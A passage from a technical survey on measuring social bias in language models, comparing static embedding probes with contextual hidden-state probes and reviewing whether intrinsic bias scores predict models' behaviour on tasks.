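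Significance tests don't solve this problem. The permutation test treats each word separately, but all 100,000 words are compared with the same sixteen attribute words, so one accidental offset can make thousands of words significant at once. With lists this short, a "medium" effect is weak evidence, since chance alone would give about a third of the words an effect at least that large. With OpenAI's encoder, about half of the words had one.

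The results on race have the same weakness, and the word lists, which ChatGPT generated, are less comparable. The white list includes "American", "British", "French" and "German", while the Black list includes "Congolese", "Ethiopian", "Haitian" and "Kenyan". Between 81% and 96% of the 100,000 words were closer to the white list. Chuthamsatid and colleagues take this as evidence of persistent racial bias.

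But the white list mostly contains more frequent words, some of which are also names of languages, and anything American counts as white. Between 78% and 93% of words were also closer to the Asian list than to the Black one, while the white and Asian lists were nearly balanced in three of the five encoders. A low baseline for the Black list alone would explain most of this pattern, but so would a real lack of text about Black people, and the study's data can't separate the two explanations. Replacing the white list with less common European nationalities, such as "Latvian", "Slovenian" and "Estonian", would help. If ordinary words are also much closer to "French" and "German" than to these, the main cause is probably frequency rather than race.

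The choice of companies has a similar effect. Three of the twelve technology companies are Huawei, Samsung and Alibaba, which may partly explain why technology words were closer to the Asian list than to the white one in four encoders.

For encoders like these, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple way to check whether cosine similarity is reliable before using it.

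### What a random vector is close to

Lists of nearest neighbours also need a baseline, which random vectors can provide. In GPT-2-large, the ten tokens closest to a random vector usually appear to have no common theme. Two tokens from one such list, "female" and "alt", have a cosine of only 0.06 with each other. Such mixed lists are expected in a space with this many dimensions. If the 50,257 rows of the embedding matrix were spread evenly over its 1,280 dimensions, even the token closest to a random vector would typically have a cosine of only about 0.12 with it, and tokens from many unrelated groups would be almost as close.

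For perhaps one random vector in five, several of the neighbouring tokens have something in common, such as being third-person singular verbs. A theme in a list of neighbours is therefore weak evidence that the direction means anything. Semantic axes can mislead in the same way. Antoniak and Mimno built an axis from randomly paired words in New York Times articles, and the five words at one end were "likelihood", "eurozone", "incentive", "downturn" and "setback". Someone who saw only those words might have concluded that the axis represented economic trouble.

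### A short protocol

The following steps catch most of these errors in a static probe, and need little more than the model's weights.

1. **Centre the table.** Remove under-trained tokens, multiply an unembedding matrix by the gain, and subtract the vocabulary mean. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) argues that centring has to come before scaling the rows to length 1.
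2. **Match frequency.** Choose target and attribute words of similar frequency, using token numbers if the training text is not available. Whole-word tokens with the same capitalization and leading space also keep spelling from affecting the result.
3. **Compare with random words.** Replace the attribute lists with, say, 1,000 pairs of random lists that match them in length and frequency. If 200 of these pairs give a difference at least as large as the real one, the real difference is unremarkable. For a single word, compare its score with those of several hundred ordinary words instead of with zero.
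4. **Vary the lists.** Repeat the test with lists from other papers and with random halves of the original lists, and publish the whole range of results. A conclusion that depends on one or two words is about those words.
5. **Report raw differences.** Give the mean cosines and their differences along with the effect size and p-value.

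## Static probes compared with contextual probes

A static probe examines a token's vector before the model processes it. A contextual probe runs the model on a text and measures a hidden state, so it can detect meanings that no token's static vector contains. However, the researcher has to choose a text, a layer and a token, and each choice can change the result.

### What the layers add to "nurse"

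The row for "nurse" combines uses such as "the nurse took her temperature", "to nurse a grudge" and "nurse shark", and the most common use probably dominates. The model's layers can use the surrounding text to tell these uses apart.

In models that predict the next token, information travels only from earlier tokens to later ones. The hidden state for "nurse" in "nurse shark" therefore contains no information about "shark", and only the hidden state for "shark" can represent the fish. A researcher who probes the hidden state for "nurse" could wrongly conclude that the model mistakes the fish for a medical nurse. BERT uses the words on both sides, so it doesn't have this limitation.

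A static probe cannot detect negation. "She is a nurse" and "She is not a nurse" use the same embedding rows, except that the second also uses the row for "not", and the cosine between "she" and "nurse" is the same in both. A hidden state at the end of the sentence can represent the difference.

Hidden states can also carry information about who is being described. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, gave models descriptions that end in the word "person", preceded by twelve attributes such as white or black, and young or old. They measured how pleasant the hidden state for "person" was. The embedding row for "person" never changes, so any difference comes from the attributes before it. Ending the descriptions with "nurse" would test whether a model evaluates a black nurse and a white nurse differently.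 A static probe can only compare the separate rows for "black", "white" and "nurse", and the rows for "black" and "white" are the same ones used when those words describe coffee or paint.

### Assembling a word from its tokens

Suppose a tokenizer splits "nursemaid" into "nurs", "em" and "aid". The subword mean simply averages the three embedding rows. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan et al., 2024) found that models instead combine the pieces into a representation of the whole word at its last token, mainly in the early and middle layers.

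To test whether this hidden state represents the word, Kaplan and colleagues fed it back into the model as an input vector. The model treated it as the complete word, although it had never received such an input during training. This worked even for arbitrary splits, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They concluded that models have an internal vocabulary larger than the tokenizer's. A word without its own row in the embedding matrix may therefore still have a single representation inside the model.

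Zhang and colleagues found results that fit this account. They compared human ratings of how pleasant words are with the words' hidden states, using different tokens of each word. The table shows the correlations.

| Model | First token | Mean of all tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
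| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The three columns are identical for single-token words, so the differences come entirely from split words. The first token does badly because the model has not yet processed the rest of the word. The mean does better partly because it includes the last token. Averaging a split word's subword rows in the embedding matrix lacks this advantage because none of those rows represents the whole word.

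An assembled hidden state still contains more than meaning. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested word arithmetic on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. For countries and capitals, they put each name after "She travelled to", took the hidden state at its last token, and checked whether calculations such as "Athens" minus "Greece" plus another country gave a result closest to the right capital. With the raw hidden states, at most about 50% of the calculations were correct.

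They then used two groups of attention heads, one that copies whole words by meaning and one that copies text token by token. The weights of the first group define a matrix that keeps the part of a hidden state that these heads transport. After hidden states were multiplied by this matrix, the arithmetic worked about as well as asking the model for the capital in a prompt. A matrix built from the second group instead raised accuracy on word-form analogies, such as "code" to "coding" and "dance" to "dancing", from around 30% to around 80%.

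The raw cosine similarity between two hidden states thus reflects both meaning and spelling, as it does in an embedding matrix. Filtering the hidden states for "nurse" and "woman" through the meaning heads would be a sensible addition to a bias probe. It would not separate gender from profession, however, because both are part of the meaning of "nurse".

### Templates, sampled sentences and averages

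The first contextual bias tests adapted WEAT to models that don't give each word a single fixed vector. In 2019, May and colleagues introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). They inserted each word from a WEAT list into simple sentences such as "This is a nurse", ran the model to get one vector per sentence, and computed the WEAT effect size from these vectors. The sentences are meant to add as little meaning as possible, although even "a" marks "nurse" as a noun rather than a verb.

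May and colleagues got mixed results with models of the time, including BERT and the first GPT. They also found suspicious patterns of sensitivity and doubted that the test's assumptions hold in general. They stressed that a positive result can be evidence of bias, but a null result is not evidence that a model is unbiased.

A single template gives a single context, and nobody knows whether it is representative. Guo and Caliskan addressed this in 2021 with the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT). For every word in the WEAT lists, they drew a sentence containing it from Reddit comments, took the word's hidden state, and computed an effect size. They repeated this 10,000 times with new sentences and combined the results:

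combined effect = Σ *w_i d_i* / Σ *w_i*, with *w_i* = 1/(*v_i* + *τ*²)

Here *d_i* is the effect size from draw *i*, *v_i* is its sampling variance, and *τ*² is the variance of the true effect between contexts. If *τ*² is large, all draws get similar weights, and the combined effect is close to a simple average.

Guo and Caliskan found evidence of every bias they tested, but its size varied with the contexts they sampled. For example, "nurse" may come from a story about a hospital in one sample and from a comment about nursing a beer in the next. The variation in bias is arguably more informative than the average, since a model could have a strong association in some contexts and the opposite one in others.

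The significance of the combined effect is much less informative. If effect sizes vary between draws with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the average over 10,000 draws is 0.003. A combined effect of 0.01 would then be significant, although it is far too small to matter.

In 2020, Bommasani and colleagues converted contextual hidden states into one static vector per word, so that any static method could be applied. For each word, they collected many sentences containing it and took its hidden states at one layer. They averaged these over the word's tokens if it was split, and then over the sentences. The resulting vectors matched human ratings of word similarity clearly better than vectors produced by running the model on the word alone.

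Such an average also mixes the senses of "nurse", in proportions that depend on the chosen sentences, but the researcher can control those proportions, for example by averaging only over sentences about hospital staff. Bommasani and colleagues also measured gender, racial and religious bias in the averaged vectors. The results differed between layers and between models, even models trained on the same data, and different bias formulas gave highly inconsistent results.

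A trained linear probe is fitted to labeled examples instead of using word lists. To test whether hidden states distinguish the noun "nurse" from the verb, a researcher could label the word as a noun or verb in 2,000 sentences, take its hidden state *h* in each, and fit a vector *w* and a number *b* so that *w · h* + *b* is positive for nouns and negative for verbs. The researcher would then measure how often the sign is correct on sentences left out of the fitting. The vector *w* also serves as a direction, much like a semantic axis. The probes of politicians' ideology in hidden states used the same approach with a continuous score.

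### The same survey, measured in the layers

The closest comparison between static and contextual probes comes from two studies that share a survey and two authors. Kozlowski and colleagues (2025) compared positions on semantic axes in embedding matrices with human ratings. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the design on hidden states.

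The contextual probe used four short prompts for each word, such as "Tell me about nurse". It averaged the hidden states of all tokens in each prompt at one layer, then averaged the results over the four prompts. As in the static probe, each axis was the mean difference between ten pairs of opposites, but their vectors were computed with the same four prompts.

| | Kozlowski and colleagues | Kozlowski and Boutyline |
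|---|---|---|
| Vectors | Rows of the embedding matrix | Hidden states at one layer |
| Main models | Gemma 3 (1B, 12B, 27B) | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 70B |
| Words | 301, all single tokens | 360 |
| Scales | 28 | 32 |
| Scales left out | Those with very variable ratings | Those too similar to others |
| Correlation with ratings | 0.3 to 0.7 | Above 0.3 to above 0.8 |

The best scales matched the ratings better in the hidden states than in the embedding matrices, while the worst did about equally well in both. The choice of scales probably doesn't explain the improvement, because removing scales with variable ratings should have helped the 2025 study. The choice of models probably doesn't explain it either, because the Llama matrices had matched the ratings less well than Gemma's. Qwen3 models gave results similar to Llama's in the hidden states.

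Other differences favour the hidden states. Averaging over four prompts removes some noise, and one prompt asked the model to define the word, which may bring out meaning that a neutral sentence would not. A cleaner comparison would use one model and the same single-token words and axes at every layer, starting with the embedding matrix's rows. Until then, the two ranges suggest that the layers add a moderate gain, and show that the matrix already contains a good part of what people agree on about a word's connotations.

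When vectors are averaged over whole prompts, "Tell me about" contributes nearly the same vector for every word, so it cancels out when the opposites are subtracted. It also shifts all words by about the same amount along an axis, which doesn't affect a correlation. But this shift makes the zero point meaningless, so a positive position for "nurse" on the kindness axis can only be interpreted by comparison with other words, as in an uncentred embedding matrix.

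The axes overlap in the hidden states too. The first three principal components explained more than 70% of the variation in the words' positions on the 32 scales, compared with about 9% if the scales were unrelated. When Kozlowski and Boutyline analysed the axis vectors themselves, the first three components explained over 45% of the variation in the small Llama model and over 33% in the large one. The first component was again evaluation, from bad to good. The second and third individually matched the survey's components poorly, but the three together spanned a space similar to the survey's.

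Hidden states often have a few dimensions with much larger values than the rest, and these could make many axes overlap even when their meanings are unrelated. An experiment by Kozlowski and Boutyline suggests that this is not the whole explanation. They shifted a word's hidden state along one axis and asked the model to rate the word on the other scales. The ratings changed more on scales whose axes had a higher cosine similarity with the shifted axis, which dimensions unrelated to meaning should not cause. All the effects were roughly ten times smaller in the 70B model, including those on the scale that matched the shift.

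### One association in twelve models

Guilbeault and Desikan's study of masculine associations and abstractness compares static and contextual vectors on the same English terms. One of its 12 models is GPT-2's input embedding matrix. For this model, they averaged the rows for each term's tokens without running GPT-2. The table averages their correlations within each type of model. A negative value means terms with more masculine associations are more abstract.

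| Type of vector | Models | Single words | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone word vectors | 4 | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| GPT-2's embedding matrix | 1 | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa | 3 | −0.06 | −0.22 |
| Encoders built to represent whole texts | 4 | −0.15 | −0.23 |

For single words, the association is strongest in the text encoders and almost absent from GPT-2's matrix, but for phrases the order is nearly reversed. In these results, the layers do not consistently strengthen or weaken a stereotype.

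Each phrase is represented by the average of its words' rows, so the abstract "nurse a grudge" and the concrete "nurse shark" both include the same row for "nurse". In GPT-2's matrix, the difference between them comes entirely from "a grudge" and "shark". Guilbeault and Desikan found that the frequency, length and part of speech of the words in a phrase accounted for roughly half of the association across models. A matrix could therefore show a strong association for phrases because abstract phrases contain different kinds of words from concrete ones, even if it has no representation of the phrase as a whole.

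The four types of model also differ in training text, size and purpose, so the table can't isolate the effect of running the model's layers. It does show that any single correlation reported for a model depends heavily on whether the test uses words or phrases.

### Directions that don't line up

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, give a reason for caution about finding a direction in the unembedding matrix and reusing it on hidden states, or the reverse. They measured each of 27 contrasts, such as male and female or different verb endings, both as a difference between rows of the matrix and as a difference between hidden states in the last layer.

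They then sorted the directions of the space by how much the rows vary along them. A contrast scores 0 if it is spread over these directions in proportion to their variance, above 0 if it lies mostly in the high-variance directions, and below 0 if it lies mostly in the low-variance ones. The hidden-state contrasts scored below 0 in all 17 models, averaging −0.28. The row contrasts scored between 0.05 and 0.10 in the four models tested, while random pairs of rows scored between −0.12 and −0.07.

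However, chance alone can produce a score below zero. In Qwen2.5-3B, random directions scored −0.18 and the hidden-state contrasts −0.27, so only the gap of about 0.1 needs an explanation. On a second measure, which compares the contrasts directly with random directions, the gap was essentially absent in the two Llama 3.2 models and reversed in OLMoE. The finding for hidden states is therefore common but not universal.

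Acharya and colleagues suggest that the model may rotate meaning into quiet directions, where it interferes less with grammar. Part of the pattern could also come from the rescaling that the learned gain allows, which leaves every prediction unchanged. Suppose the contrast is (1, 1) in both the rows and the hidden states. Multiplying the first dimension of every row by 3 and dividing the first dimension of every hidden state by 3 changes the row contrast to (3, 1) and the hidden-state contrast to (1/3, 1). The first dimension then holds 90% of the row contrast's squared length but only 10% of the hidden-state contrast's. If the rows varied equally in both dimensions before, they now vary most in the first, so the row contrast lies mostly in the rows' highest-variance dimension and the hidden-state contrast lies mostly outside it.

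To support their interpretation, Acharya and colleagues added the strong-direction part and the weak-direction part of each contrast to the hidden states. The strong part disrupted the prediction of ordinary text more than the weak part in three of five models, but not in Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral 7B. The result in the three models would also be expected from scale alone, because adding a vector of a given size changes the scores more along directions where the rows are large.

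Whatever the cause, a gender axis built from rows may be a poor guide to gender in the hidden states. Building the axis from the same kind of vector it will measure is safer. Most of the 27 contrasts concern grammar or simple facts, so the pattern may differ for directions such as kind versus cruel.

### Alternatives to cosine similarity

A shared component can dominate cosine similarity in hidden states, as it can in embedding matrices. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a projection instead. They trained a linear classifier to separate 25 pleasant words from 25 unpleasant ones, and used its weight vector *v* as a pleasantness direction. The score of a hidden state *E* is the dot product *E · v*, so components of *E* at right angles to *v* don't affect it. Cosine similarity would also divide by the length of *E*, so a large component unrelated to pleasantness would shrink the score.

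If the shared component has a part along *v*, it shifts every projection score equally. Zhang and colleagues subtract one group's average score from another's, which removes the shift. They also divide by the standard deviation, so their measure, like WEAT's effect size, does not show the absolute size of the difference.

A second alternative is meant for comparing two versions of a model. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller dataset, changes the geometry of the hidden states, so a change in a cosine may not reflect a change in associations. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes each sentence by its cosines with a fixed set of 1,000 anchor sentences, then measures straight-line distances between these lists of cosines.

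Suppose there are only two anchors, and a sentence about nurses has cosines of (0.8, 0.3) with them, a favourable sentence has (0.7, 0.4) and an unfavourable one has (0.4, 0.6). The sentence about nurses is 0.14 from the favourable sentence and 0.50 from the unfavourable one, so its score is 0.50 − 0.14 = 0.36. If fine-tuning moves it to (0.6, 0.5) and leaves the other two in place, the distances become 0.14 and 0.22. The score falls by 0.28 to 0.08, a shift towards the unfavourable side.

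Jeliński and colleagues used this shift to identify which fine-tuned versions of Llama had become more biased on a safety benchmark. Given a random pair of versions, one that had become more biased and one that had not, the method ranked them correctly 96% of the time, compared with 78% for a SEAT-style score and 50% for guessing. Both changes were necessary, since straight-line distance on the original hidden states reached only 79% and cosine similarity between the lists of cosines reached 78%.

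The method measures only change in a model as a whole, so it can't be used to determine whether the original model was fair or which groups are affected. It was also much weaker in Gemma, where the shift had no correlation with harmfulness after fine-tuning that trained only a small set of added weights. The same idea works for embedding matrices, since Lee and colleagues compared models by the cosines among a fixed set of tokens.

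### What a trained probe has learned

A trained probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) is a useful example because it applies the same kind of classifier before and after the model's layers. The study used StereoSet, which contains sentences in versions that repeat or contradict a stereotype, such as "The Hispanic is usually dirty" and "The Hispanic is usually clean". The classifier received vectors for both versions in random order and had to identify the stereotypical one.

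The classifier was right 73% of the time when given only GPT-2 Small's initial vectors, before any layer had run. It was right 52% of the time, about the level of guessing, when given the vectors that encode only word positions. With the outputs of the attention heads in all twelve layers, it was again right about 73% of the time. D'Souza concludes that the model "inherits bias from the encodings".

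A simpler explanation is that stereotypes in the dataset tend to be insults. A classifier that had learned only that "dirty" is worse than "clean" would often pick the right sentence without any information about Hispanic people. This would also explain why the layers added nothing, since the pleasantness of single words is already in the rows. Accuracy ranged from 63% for religion to 78% for race. Removing the group names from the sentences would test this explanation. If accuracy stayed near 73%, the classifier would be detecting unpleasant words rather than stereotypes.

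D'Souza found that removing about 5% of the neurons in the attention heads reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Removing the most influential neurons from the model barely changed its preference for stereotyped sentences. In Llama 3.2 1B, that preference fell from 58.2% to 57.7%, where 50% would mean no preference. D'Souza attributes this to other parts of the model carrying the same information. The classifier may also have relied on information that the model doesn't use when choosing between sentences.

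Large classifiers can also learn a task from scratch. D'Souza's classifier for GPT-2's attention outputs had nearly 19 million weights in its first layer and only 4,229 examples. Even a simple linear probe can be too flexible. A hidden state in an 8B Llama model has 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe can separate 50 such vectors under any labelling, even a random one, as long as none of them is a linear combination of the others. The evidence that Zhang and colleagues' pleasantness classifier is valid therefore comes from its correlations with human ratings of other words, not from its ability to separate its 50 training words.

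Testing a probe on new sentences guards against simple memorization, but those sentences often contain words from the training set, so the probe can still succeed by memorizing each word's label. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave every word a random label and trained the probe to predict it, which the probe could do only by using the word's identity. If a probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its success is little evidence about the model. A probe trained to distinguish "nurse" as a noun from "nurse" as a verb should be tested on ambiguous words that never occur in its training data, such as "cook" and "guard".

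### Template, layer and pooling

The recent contextual studies all measure hidden states, but not at the same place.

| Study | Text given to the model | Layer | How one vector is formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozlowski and Boutyline | Four prompts about a word | 30% or 50% of the way through | Mean over all tokens |
| Acharya and colleagues | The word alone | Last | Pooled over its tokens |
| Jeliński and colleagues | Short sentences about groups | Last | Mean over all tokens |
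| Zhang and colleagues | Descriptions ending in "person" | All, one by one | Last token of the word |

Results were fairly stable in two of these studies. Kozlowski and Boutyline got similar results from each of their four prompts, and when they used the last token of the prompt instead of the mean. Jeliński and colleagues tried six sets of templates and six sets of favourable and unfavourable sentences. The rate of correct rankings averaged 90% across the templates and 86% across the sentence sets, with little variation in either. Pooling mattered more in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, where using the wrong token of a split word halved the correlation. The last token of a prompt avoids this problem because it comes after the whole word.

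The choice of layer is harder to justify. Kozlowski and Boutyline chose layer 8 of the small Llama model and layer 40 of the large one after preliminary tests of which layers showed clear semantic structure. That is reasonable, but if a study tries 28 layers and reports the best fit, part of that fit is luck. Researchers could solve this by using half of the scales to choose the layer and reporting results for the other half. The last layer is a common default, but it may be a poor place to look for meaning because it is mainly used to predict the next token. After "She works as a nurse", it may represent "at" or "in" more than nursing.

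The main advantage of static probes is that they avoid these choices. With a contextual probe, two researchers can use the same model, word and formula and still measure different vectors.

### The dispute over *From Tokens to Thoughts*

The first version of *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) drew a broad conclusion about language models from their input vectors alone. Shani and colleagues took words from classic psychology experiments in which people judged which things belong to a category and how typical they are. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. They clustered the models' vectors for these words and compared the clusters with the human categories.

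The clusters matched the categories well, but the distances within a category matched the typicality ratings poorly. The models' clusters also lost less detail than the human categories for the same amount of compression, by a measure from information theory. Shani and colleagues concluded that language models favour statistical compression, while people keep more nuance.

Critics objected that a row of the embedding matrix is only the model's input. The model's layers may compute that robins are typical birds even if the rows lack that information. The defence is that the participants judged isolated words, so vectors without context are the natural match. But people who read "robin" on its own still use everything they know about birds. The closer counterpart is the hidden state that a model computes when it processes the word alone or in a neutral prompt.

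The objection weakens the typicality finding more than the clustering finding. If the rows for birds cluster together, the model has that information from the start, whatever later measurements show. The weak match with typicality shows only that the rows lack information about typicality. Kozlowski and Boutyline didn't test typicality, but they recovered graded human judgements of words from the middle layers, in some cases with correlations above 0.8. A later version of *From Tokens to Thoughts* also examines how conceptual structure moves between layers during training, which answers part of the criticism.

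For stereotypes too, a static probe can detect an association in the embeddings but can't rule one out in the model's output. If "nurse" is clearly closer to "woman" than to "man" in an embedding matrix, and the result passes the usual checks, the association is present in the model's input. If "nurse" is equally close to both words, the model may still complete "The nurse said that" with "she" nine times out of ten.

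## From vectors to behaviour

Suppose a researcher finds that "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man" in a model's embedding matrix, and warns that a hiring tool built on the model will treat men who apply for nursing jobs unfairly. The warning needs five premises:

1. The score measures an association between nursing and women.
2. The association is in the model and not only in the measure.
3. The model uses the association when it processes text.
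4. Using it changes the outputs in the direction that the score indicates.
5. The change matters to someone.

If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a chance of only 33%.

### The evidence for each premise

There is good evidence that scores measure associations on general scales, such as kind to cruel. Positions on such scales in Gemma's embedding matrices correlated with survey ratings at 0.3 to 0.7. Nobody seems to have run a comparable check for social groups in a current model's matrix. Many published tests also lack the controls for word frequency, spelling and word lists needed to show that an association is in the model and not only in the measure.

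The best evidence that models use the associations in their matrices comes from the two experiments in which editing token vectors changed the models' answers. Studies of hidden states offer similar evidence. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found that a user's gender, race and socioeconomic status affect a model's internal representation of the user's expertise, even where tests of the outputs detect no disparity. Editing this representation changed how the models answered questions and made hiring decisions.

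*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. The models' decisions were about equally favourable for prompts associated with Black and white people, but the difference between the hidden states for the two sets of prompts grew over the layers. Steering along this difference reversed decisions in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, but tended to make the output incoherent in Llama-3.1. Steering worked best on prompts associated with white people in Gemma-3 and on those associated with Black people in Qwen2.5, so the direction of an effect is hard to predict from the internal difference alone.

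These interventions show that an association can affect a model's output when the experimenter sets its strength, but not that it does so without intervention. The even-handed outputs suggest that, in these tests, the association mostly had no such effect without intervention.

Whether a change in a model's behaviour matters depends on how people use the model, and the vectors contain no information about that use. A filter that mistakes African American English for hate speech silences its speakers, whereas a slightly higher probability of "she" in a test sentence harms nobody.

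That leaves the premise that outputs change in the measured direction, which researchers have mostly tested by correlating the two kinds of measure.

### Word vectors and the systems built on them

Intrinsic measures such as WEAT assess bias in a model's vectors or internal states, while extrinsic measures assess it in the model's behaviour on a task. Researchers working on removing bias from word vectors had long assumed that lowering a WEAT score would make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no study that had confirmed this, so they tested it in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020).

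They trained word2vec and fastText vectors, computed WEAT effect sizes, and built systems on the vectors. They then measured how much the systems' precision and recall differed between groups. One task was coreference, working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", a biased system is more likely to make a mistake if "he" becomes "she". The other tasks were detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

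To get many data points, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also raised and lowered the bias. They either deleted stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text, or moved the vectors for pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart after training. After each change, they repeated both measurements.

The only clear result across hundreds of trained systems was a moderate positive correlation between WEAT scores and system bias for coreference with word2vec. Most other combinations showed no correlation, and some showed a negative one. With unmodified fastText vectors, the English hate speech detector was 10 points more precise for tweets targeting men than for those targeting women, but with unmodified word2vec vectors it was 4 points less precise. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress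 in removing bias.

However, the WEAT scores and the tasks were often about different stereotypes. For example, the WEAT lists contrasted mathematics with the arts, or family words with career words such as "salary" and "office", while the coreference sentences were about physicians and secretaries. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the English experiments with 45 versions of the vectors and added word lists taken from the tasks. The table gives the range of rank correlations for both kinds of vectors.

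| Task | Standard WEAT lists | Lists taken from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

With matched lists, WEAT predicts bias in coreference well. The correlations are probably higher than they would be for vectors in ordinary use, because Katô and Miyao pushed the tested association to extremes, which makes any relationship easier to see. Matched lists helped little with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, whereas coreference depends directly on how closely a pronoun and an occupation are associated.

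They also warn against replacing the coreference test with WEAT. A system using vectors with a WEAT of 0 still had an F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences.

### Nineteen pretrained models

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022), Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues also tested whether intrinsic measures of bias correlate with bias in tasks, but for whole language models. They used 19 models, including BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. One intrinsic measure was CEAT, which applies WEAT to hidden states from sampled sentences. Another was the increase in the probability of words like "happy" when a sentence mentions a particular group. The tasks were detecting toxic text and continuing sentences from Wikipedia. For each measure, they computed how much a model's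 scores varied between groups, then correlated the intrinsic variances with the task variances across models.

The correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and few were significantly positive. Only 12 of the models were suitable for the continuation task. With 12 data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant, so the analysis could easily have missed moderate relationships.

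Matching the two measures sometimes strengthened their correlation here too. When Cao and colleagues replaced CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones, its correlation with gender differences in the toxicity of continuations rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Most of the other correlations with toxicity also rose but remained statistically insignificant.

*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with task bias explained only 2.5% of the variance in that bias once it used a different dataset from the task. Strong correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic measures can therefore depend on shared test material.

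### Current models: correlations of 0.94 and 0.20

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found much stronger correlations in Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models. Using coreference sentences about 40 occupations, they scored each occupation by how often the model took a male pronoun to refer to it, minus how often it took a female pronoun to refer to it. They computed this score once from the model's next-token probabilities and again from its answers to multiple-choice prompts. The two sets of scores had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. For other kinds of bias, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but could be as low as 0.42 for nationality.

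This result has little bearing on static probes, because "intrinsic" here refers to output probabilities, not vectors. The two scores come from nearly the same test in two formats. The correlation is also calculated across occupations within one model, whereas the earlier studies compared different vectors or models. If prompting halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% while the correlation stayed high. Sivakumar and colleagues thus show that a model keeps the same pattern of stereotypes across formats, but the amount of bias can change a lot.

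*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) gives better evidence that internal measures can track behaviour. It introduces BiasLens, which compares vectors for concepts inside the model. BiasLens scores correlated strongly with a common output measure, with coefficients close to 1 in two Gemma models. BiasLens is not a static probe, but its results suggest that part of the problem in earlier studies was the choice of internal measure.

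The newest study, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), tests whether associations affect decisions, using Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the country's elite. Given only a surname, eight models distributed 100 points over possible levels of university prestige, and again over types of secondary school. The association is how many more points elite surnames received for high status than common surnames did. The models also scored 192 invented profiles for university admission, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Only the surname in each profile changed.

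| Model | Association (points) | Effect on decisions (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 |

Rare surnames without elite associations got far fewer points than elite ones, so rarity doesn't explain the associations. The correlation between the two columns of raw scores was 0.20, but with eight models the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the correlation is nearly uninformative. But in the table, elite surnames had practically no effect on the decisions of the two models with the strongest associations, and the only nominally significant advantage for elite names was in a model with one of the weakest.

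Each profile contained explicit evidence, which limited how much a name could affect the decision. Most profiles also included weights for combining that evidence, but removing the weights produced no significant elite advantage either. A model might rely more on a surname if it had no other evidence. Abdullah X measured associations by prompting. Static probes are further removed from decisions than prompting is, so predictions based on them would presumably need even more supporting evidence.

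### Why a correlation can be weak

A weak correlation can mean that a model's associations have little effect on what it does, but it can also come from noisy measures. If the reliability of a measure is its correlation with a repetition of itself, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of vector measure × reliability of task measure)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.2, or about 0.36. This would not be significant in a study with 19 models.

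*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared intrinsic measures of bias for models like BERT and found that many give incompatible results, depending on the templates, the vectors and the formula. This is a good reason to doubt the vector measures, since two measures of the same bias that disagree can't both match a model's behaviour.

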